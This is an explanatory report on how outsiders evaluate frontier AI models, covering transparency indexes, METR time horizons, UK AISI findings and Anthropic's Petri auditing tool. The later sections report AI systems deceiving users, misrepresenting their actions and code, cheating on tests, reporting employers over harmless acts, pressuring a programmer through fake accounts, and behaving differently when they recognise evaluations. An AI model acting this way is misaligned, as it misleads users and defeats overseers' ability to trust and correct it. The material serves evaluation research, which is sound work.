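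Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents 28 system cards as trading cards, so that readers can compare a company's successive models and look for gaps in its reporting. The AI Safety Index also tracks changes to safety frameworks, and its 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Anthropic still kept its overall grade of C+, which shows how an average can hide an important change.

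### Disclosure and safety

Scorecards can give the same company opposite ratings. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) built a system that searches the web for a model's documentation on each topic in a list. Three language models then vote on whether the coverage is detailed, superficial or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. xAI scored about 80%, among the best, in the same month that Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, tied for last place.

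Both results may be accurate, although neither measures how safe xAI's models are. Mamirov and colleagues assign 45% of their score to safety tests and critical risks, which xAI's cards discuss, while about a third of the Stanford indicators concern data, computing and other inputs, on which xAI discloses almost nothing. Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed documentation for Grok 4.1, while the Stanford team scored the older Grok 3.

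Both methods can reward good writing. Wan and colleagues supplied sample answers in 2025 and observed that almost all of IBM's disclosures copied the samples' format. IBM's answers also had substance, including the licensed data sources behind its model, which no other company revealed. But IBM earned credit on the index for publishing its model's scores on a test of harmful behaviour, and would have earned the same credit if the scores had been terrible. A company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers might focus on the heavily weighted categories and neglect the rest, although they argue that their design reduces this risk.

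The people who make these scorecards do not claim to certify models. Wan and colleagues describe transparency as a means to other goals, and they see the index as a way to influence companies as well as measure them. As evidence of that influence, they cite disclosures about the security of model weights. An earlier study had found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that made security promises to the Biden White House had published nothing about keeping them. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections. The two groups of companies differ, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, but some of the eight disclosed their protections for the first time in response to the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring openness where market pressure has not produced it, such as on training data.

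The Future of Life Institute likewise relies on reputation. Max Tegmark, its president, said of the first edition that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody", and the institute publishes advice on how each company could raise its grade with fairly modest effort. A company could follow some of that advice on paper, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, without changing much else. Other recommendations, such as OpenAI removing its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, would require real change. The institute's survey and its use of news reports and outside benchmarks partly answer the objection that it only reads what companies choose to publish. Its grades still show the gap between disclosure and safety, since all nine companies scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned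 business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

Scorecards built from public documents cannot establish whether a company's statements are true. When a developer describes how it protects its model weights, the Stanford team can check whether the description is specific enough to earn the point, but not whether the protections exist. Verifying the protections requires the kind of inside access a few reviewers have had at Anthropic and OpenAI.

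No company pays for its grade, but the Stanford centre that hosts the transparency index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the index's lead authors took a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed both facts and says that the partnerships did not affect the results and that the author left the project after the scores were final. The Future of Life Institute has a different kind of interest, because it campaigns for stricter control of the companies it grades.

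Both indexes lag behind companies' model releases. The 2025 transparency index took a year to produce, and its assessment of OpenAI was based on o3. By the end of the month it appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The July 2026 AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5. Its top grade for Anthropic therefore does not reflect the hidden safeguard, the export controls or the changes to the filters that followed.

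## Measuring capability on every release: METR's time horizons

Checking a company's description of a model's abilities requires running the model. METR, the non-profit that tested Mythos 5 before its launch, has done this since March 2025 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese developers. It reports each model's result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

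### How METR calculates a time horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example of a task lasting several hours: debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

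METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

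Next, METR puts the model in a harness, adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. METR uses both software and staff to check for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and reviewers rescore runs where necessary. METR also checks that the model had enough tokens, the units of text it reads and writes.

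METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures. The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and one way to write it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

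Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has an estimated 50% horizon of 320 minutes, or five hours and 20 minutes. If β were 1, the formula would give the model an 80% chance on a task of 80 minutes, 50% on one of 320 minutes, and 20% on one of 1,280 minutes. METR estimates β from the data, so the real curve may be steeper or flatter. The confidence interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or from just under three hours to just over 12. METR calculates it by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the tasks and runs, so it reflects chance in which tasks were included in the suite.

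A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes and found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

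### The 2025 trend and the January 2026 revision

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, at about 50 minutes. The horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

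By the end of 2025 the best models were passing so many of the tasks that METR needed harder ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also removed 15 tasks and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or the task was easy to reward-hack.

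It then ran 14 of the 33 models in the old series on the new suite. The table shows the time horizons of five of them, in minutes, with confidence intervals.

| Model | Old suite | January 2026 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
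| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

None of these models had changed. A newspaper that compared GPT-5's old score with Opus 4.5's new one would have reported a 132% improvement, but the gap is 109% when both models are scored on the old suite and 50% when both are scored on the new one. People can also quote a score without saying which version of the suite it came from. *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, gave Opus 4.5's horizon as four hours and 50 minutes, and within the month the current figure was half an hour longer.

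The revision also made progress look faster. Estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, so Opus 4.5's time horizon was 54 times that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 91 times on the new one. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

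Outsiders can see this because METR published both sets of estimates with the data, and tested the effect of its new software separately from the effect of the new tasks. But it could not rerun every old model. Some were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different harness. To extend the trend back to 2019, METR combined the old scores for those three with the new scores for later models. In the combined trend, the time horizon doubles every 196 days, the same as in the original, although the earliest points come from a different test.

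### When models outgrow the tasks

Within a few months, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon precisely when the model fails many long tasks. If the model fails only a few, the estimate depends heavily on those few, and one more success or failure can move it by hours.

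Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, but the result convinced her that her January forecasts had been much too conservative. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that 12 hours was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2. Taken alone, the interval for Opus 4.6 does not rule out a horizon as short as GPT-5.2's. Because both models attempted the same suite of tasks, comparing them task by task would be a fairer way to tell which is better.

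In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For a model in that range, the test can still indicate that its time horizon is probably longer than most of METR's tasks, but it can't rank the model against another that also passes nearly all of them.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026, adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), relying partly on reporting by The Information, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

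Longer tasks solve the ceiling problem, but their human completion times are less certain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite, and most human times in the November suite are also estimates. Having three people complete each of the other 26 long tasks in the January suite would take at least 624 hours of skilled work, assuming eight hours per task and no failures. Three attempts at a single week-long task would take 120 hours. As models improve, measurements of their time horizons therefore depend increasingly on estimates of how long tasks take people.

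Kinniment and colleagues also added tasks that depend on judgment and that a program cannot check. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, said that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and METR called its result "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Because METR has few such tasks and relies on human graders, it cannot yet plot progress on them as it does for its other tasks.

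### How precise the numbers are

Most published criticism of the series concerns the horizons of particular models. *How to game the METR plot* found that only 14 tasks in the original suite were between one and four hours long, the range in which the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell. A developer that happened to train its model on a few similar problems could have gained a noticeable lead. To keep its private tasks from developers, METR requires the companies hosting open models to store none of the test data, but a developer can still train its model on the same kinds of work.

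The human times add another source of error. METR treats each one as exact, including those based on a single attempt or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis written under the name ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the confidence intervals widened by 14%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon would then be anywhere from about two hours and 20 minutes to more than 12 hours.

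ErnestScribbler included people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, and horizons rose by 28–47%. METR sees a bias in the opposite direction, because its human testers start each task without prior context, as a new employee or a freelancer would, and so probably need longer than someone who works on the same system every day. The models' horizons would be shorter if they were measured against an experienced employee.

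The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. An error that lengthens every horizon by the same proportion does not change how fast horizons grow. The doubling time would be affected if METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

A steady doubling time does not mean that models gain the same amount of ability with each doubling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take. Fithian found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold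 gains. METR's chart probably overstates the early progress from GPT-4 and understates the later progress.

The horizons may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to models. At 80% reliability, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam got the longer figures by converting the models' scores on another index into METR's units, so his comparison is stronger evidence against extrapolation than against METR's own measurements. But METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

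### The effect of the harness

A model's harness limits what it can do in a test. If the model runs out of tokens halfway through a task or cannot work out how to call a tool, METR records a failure that may have little to do with the model's ability. METR therefore chooses among several harnesses for each new model, including some that developers made for their own products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This gives each model a fair chance, but a higher score can also come from a better harness.

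In January 2026 METR moved from Vivaria, the testing software it had built, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran five models on the old tasks using both systems.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
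| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Switching the test software added 42 minutes to Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon. On the old suite, it led Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's previous release, by only eight minutes, so changing the software made about five times as much difference as changing the model. Some of the 42-minute gain was due to chance. When METR compared results task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 differed by more than chance would explain, and both did better with Vivaria. On the new suite, o3's horizon was almost the same with either software (116 and 119 minutes).

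In METR's tests, the harness usually mattered less than the choice of tasks, but METR had tuned both of the setups it compared. The comparison therefore does not show how much worse a model would do with a careless tester, or how much better it would do if a developer's engineers spent weeks on it. A horizon is best read as a lower limit on what the model could do with more effort. A difference of a few minutes between two models should be ignored unless both had the same tools, budget and number of attempts.

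### Time, coverage and access

About 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day. In practice, METR needs at least one to two weeks per model, because software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs. At two weeks per model, a team working on one model at a time could measure 26 a year.

That is far fewer than developers release, and METR does not promise to cover them all. In August 2026 its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models with no time horizon. METR favours releases whose results would help assess the risk of models acting on their own, and sometimes picks one out of curiosity. Readers therefore cannot infer anything about a model's capability or safety from its absence.

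When METR does test a model, it can publish quickly. It published a time horizon for Grok 4 on 20 July 2025, 11 days after the launch and a month before the date on xAI's model card. Its policy is to publish every estimate it is confident in once the model is public, and it keeps a dated log of additions and corrections. A March 2026 entry records a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

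METR has less freedom when it tests a model before release. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with access through the developer interface for 10 business days, half the time that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate. Anthropic did not pay METR. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This process gives Anthropic more influence over the summary's wording than it has over the public chart.

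These early tests also do not form a series, because in September METR used a different and much smaller set of tasks from the one it had given Mythos 5 in June. One task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in which a model tries to train a small language model faster under a tight budget, appears in the evaluations of both Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It was the main test behind METR's (2026) judgment that Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". That judgment also relied on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic, so part of the evidence came from the model's developer. METR made its observations by 23 September, and they became public on 9 November.

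### The UK AI Security Institute's reports

The UK AI Security Institute also tracks the capabilities of many models, but as a government body it can cover dangers that METR's tasks don't, such as biology and chemistry. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release, though Google provided Gemini 2.5 only after release. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing more than 30 models. It estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. That figure and METR's doubling times come from different tasks and periods, so the gap between them is not evidence that either is wrong.

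The institute also tests safeguards. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way round one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours to do the same for a model released six months later. They eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

The report gives trends across models instead of a full set of scores for each named release. The institute also keeps its most sensitive test material private, because publishing a working attack or a detailed weapons test would be dangerous. As a result, the report is less useful than METR's chart for checking one company's claim about one model, even though the institute may have seen more of that model.

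### Checking a safety claim against a time horizon

Measuring capability across releases can help test developers' claims. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work alone for extended periods. METR added the model to its chart on 20 February, 15 days after the release. A long time horizon would make OpenAI's claim harder to believe but would not refute it, because the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can finish, not how long it can work unsupervised.

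A short horizon is weaker evidence. It makes a claim that the model lacks an ability plausible, but the model may have scored low because it had a poor harness or because it recognised the test and held back. Because the tasks are nearly all about software, a model with a short horizon could still be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

A time horizon does not measure whether safeguards work. Testing what Fable 5's weights can do would not show whether its classifiers stop an attacker. When Anthropic loosened its biology filters in August, the model's underlying abilities stayed the same, but the risk to the public may have changed.

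A time horizon also cannot establish that a company followed its own rules. METR stated that its tests of Opus 5.5 were not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Separate behavioural tests address alignment, and METR has looked at company documents in other reviews. No law or contract requires a developer to act when its model's horizon passes a given length, unless the developer has written such a limit into its own safety framework.

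## Cheap automated tests of behaviour: Petri

Anthropic released Petri as an open-source tool in October 2025. It has one AI model converse with another to test for behaviour that METR's time horizons don't measure, such as lying to users, helping people commit crimes or undermining supervisors. Anyone with ordinary paid access to a model can run Petri on it without asking the developer, and can repeat the test on the next release. Anthropic calls each run an "audit", but in Brundage and colleagues' terms it is an evaluation, because it examines the model's answers and not the company's records.

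### How a run works

A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to put the model in. For example, the model might be working as an assistant at a company and find evidence of fraud in the files.

A second model, the auditor, turns the seed into a conversation. It writes the tested model's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. Any email the tested model sends or file it deletes exists only in the simulation. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach, so one run may have several branches. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

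Anthropic says Petri lets a researcher test an idea about a model's behaviour with "only minutes of hands-on effort". Computing costs extra, and the amount depends on how long the conversations run and which models act as auditor and judge. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a standard test of 362 conversations per model but does not give its price.

For the first study, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models. The models deceived users, subverted oversight and cooperated with misuse, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025) reported problems in all 14. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the seeds are designed to provoke bad behaviour and a model needs to fail only a few to count as having a problem. Some of the failures were also errors of judgment rather than malice. Anthropic found that models sometimes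 tried to report their employer for "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

### Later versions and outside use

Version 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. The new seeds cover situations such as collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models did, often by taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

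Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with one another. A model's deception score depends on how many seeds give it a chance to deceive, and that number is largely arbitrary. A score of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean the model deceives one user in ten.

Version 3.0, released later in 2026, separated the auditor from the tested model in the software so that users can adapt each separately. It also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines a single behaviour in more depth. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

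According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. One test simulates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, working as a research assistant inside the company. The scenarios vary the purpose of the research, the activity, how much autonomy the model has, and whether a new model is about to replace it. Because a run can branch, evaluators can count a bad outcome on the last branch, on any branch, or as an average over all branches. Counting any branch always gives a score at least as high as the other two methods, so a change of method between releases could be mistaken for a change in the model's behaviour.

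### A developer's test, marked by models

Anthropic wrote most of Petri's original seed scenarios, chose the traits to score, and then ranked its own model at or near the top in both published comparisons. Outsiders can, however, inspect the code and the scenarios, replace them, and rerun the tests, which they cannot do with most of the tests in a system card. But a developer can also train a model on the published scenarios until it passes them. Anthropic keeps some scenarios from its similar internal audit unpublished so that they stay out of future training data, which makes the public version easier to prepare for than the internal one.

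In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, so that people would see the results as neutral. The transfer removes Anthropic's control over future versions but doesn't change who wrote the existing seeds, so an evaluator who wants an independent result should add private ones.

A model used as a judge may favour answers that resemble its own. For version 2.0, Anthropic used two auditors (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1) and three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1). Averaging scores from three companies' models reduces the effect of any one company's bias, but Opus 4.5 still scored its own transcripts, and averaging would not correct for problems that all three judges miss.

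Human readers don't always judge transcripts better than automated graders do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), an independent tester who writes as peralice describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The tester skimmed the transcripts that the automated grader had marked as cheating and suspected that the grader was faulty. On a closer reading, the tester found that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code and that the grader was right.

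### Comparing two releases

Suppose an evaluator gives an old release 500 prompts and a new release 500 different ones. The old model behaves badly on 20 of its prompts (4%) and the new one on 30 (6%). A headline could truthfully say that failures had risen by half, but the sample is too small to establish that the model got worse. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test with fresh prompts, is:

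SE = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 500) ≈ 0.014

The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to +4.7 points. The new release may be much worse, the same, or slightly better.

Evaluators usually want a test with 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that really exists. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts each release needs is:

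n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.02² ≈ 1,860

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The difference is squared in the denominator, so detecting a one-point difference would take roughly four times as many prompts.

An evaluator can often manage with fewer by giving both models the same prompts. Some prompts trip up nearly every model and others almost none, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. The 500 prompts might produce these results:

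| | New release behaves well | New release behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Old release behaves well** | 465 | 15 |
| **Old release behaves badly** | 5 | 15 |

The failure rates are still 4% and 6%, but now only the 20 prompts on which the models differ matter. The new release failed 15 of these and the old release failed the other five. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The standard error falls to 0.9 points, and with this much overlap between the models' failures, the evaluator needs about 780 prompts for 80% power instead of 1,860 per release. If the failures overlapped only by chance, pairing would not reduce the number of prompts needed.

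Petri gets only part of this benefit. Its auditor reacts to what the tested model writes, so two models that start from the same seed soon have different conversations. Its totals can also make the results look more precise than they are. In version 2.0 each model received 1,086 scores, but these came from three judges reading the same 362 conversations, produced by running 181 seeds once with each of two auditors. Even if all 362 conversations were independent, the standard error in the example would be 1.6 points. A standard run could detect a large change between releases but would usually miss a two-point one.

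The auditor and judge also have to stay the same, or the comparison will mix the effects of changing them with differences between the tested models. An evaluator who kept the old transcripts can easily adjust for a new judge by having it score them, even after the developer has withdrawn the old model. A new auditor requires new conversations with the old model, so the evaluator still needs access to it.

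### Changes after release

A model's name may not always refer to the same system, although the example so far assumes that it does. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filters in August, for instance, and companies do not announce every change.

The best-known early attempt to track such changes from outside is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their first results, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had made the model less capable.

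Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that all the numbers in the test were prime. They tried composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "not prime", so neither was good at telling primes from composites. The code result also came from the way the test was designed. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted that as a failure to run, even when the code was correct. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and revised their result to a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%.

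Both sides were partly right. The model's behaviour had changed enough to break software that relied on it, which the study was designed to detect, but the figures were poor evidence of lost ability. Any series of repeated tests can make a change in behaviour look like a loss of ability if its questions all have the same correct answer or its scoring depends on formatting.

Newer methods test whether the system itself has changed, without judging the quality of its answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collected many answers to the same prompts from a commercial service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tested statistically whether both sets could have come from the same source. Of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those produced with Meta's published weights. The difference could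 come from a compressed copy, altered settings or another model.

Nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has a trusted copy of those companies' closed models, so an evaluator can only compare today's answers with answers saved at launch. This comparison may reveal that something changed, but not what. Will Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), also found that text-only tests have difficulty detecting subtle substitutions, such as a lightly compressed model or a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper one. Hardware that certifies which model is running could solve this problem, but the provider would have to install it. For now, the practical use of these cheap tests is to help evaluators decide when to rerun the expensive ones.

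### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a more serious threat to a series of behaviour tests than sampling error, because a bigger sample doesn't reduce it. If a new release fails less often than the old one, it may behave better or just be better at recognising tests.

Evaluation awareness can develop within a single training run. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, compared an early and a late snapshot of one model. The early snapshot showed evaluation awareness in 2% of cases and the late one in 20.6%.

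By the end of 2026 the share was far higher in some tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

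Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something narrower. An investigator model uses tools that read the tested model's internal activity, and a judge then decides whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the other results for evaluation awareness. Outsiders can't use the same method to produce their own estimate because they lack white-box access.

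Black-box tests can roughly measure the effect. peralice took one environment that tempts models to cheat and added a line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An evaluator whose test included the line, making its purpose obvious, would have reported that cheating fell by 46 points between the two releases. Without the line, cheating fell by 23 points, so half of the apparent improvement would have come from the newer model's reaction to the line. The work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also shows the limits of cheap testing, as such measurements are expensive enough that peralice tried only one wording.

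Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents at OpenAI respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models handled these situations worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation substantially improved the results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

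Those results suggest that a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than merely knowing that it is being tested. They are compatible with peralice's results, because the added line also mentioned what the benchmark measured. The size and even the direction of the error may differ between models and between tests, so an evaluator cannot apply a standard correction to every good result.

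In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real programmer outside the test to accept harmful code. No other model that either AISI or Anthropic tested was as aggressive. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are improved training and awareness of being evaluated.

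### Models that recognise the person asking

A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be using it. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published a study of this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. Claude Code includes the user's account email address in the text the model reads, so the model can often tell who is asking.

They created 280 user profiles in four equal groups: well-known AI figures, people with invented names at the same organisations, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. Claude models then predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded other answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. The right response to each task did not depend on the user's identity.

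The shifts were small on average. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. The shifts were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to be suspicious of Emily Bender.

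Chance is an unlikely explanation for Askell's effect, even though it was the largest of 280, because it lay nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Zhong and colleagues then compared her with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence in 22 of them, significantly in 16. The ranking of individuals only partly held in a full repeat on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, where AI safety researchers again took eight of the top ten places but Askell came 45th.

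In the main experiment, a judge found that the models explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials and being evaluated in only 1.5%. In the comparison of 24 models, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, but their behaviour still shifted. A drop in how often models mention their awareness from one release to the next is therefore poor evidence that awareness no longer affects their behaviour.

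The study measured predictions, grades and answers to single requests, and none of the shifts it found was obviously harmful. Still, Petri's scenarios mostly use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with a real and important user. An evaluator who tests one release from a personal account and the next from a safety institute's account may also introduce a shift about as large as the two-point difference in the worked example. The grading result suggests that evaluators should keep the identity constant for judges too.

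### Attempts to fix the problem

Most of the work so far has aimed to make tests look more like ordinary use. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each message the auditor writes and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds by hand, with more specific names and places and less obvious temptations. On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. If a model had voiced suspicion in 40% of conversations, a 47.3% reduction would bring that down to about 21%.

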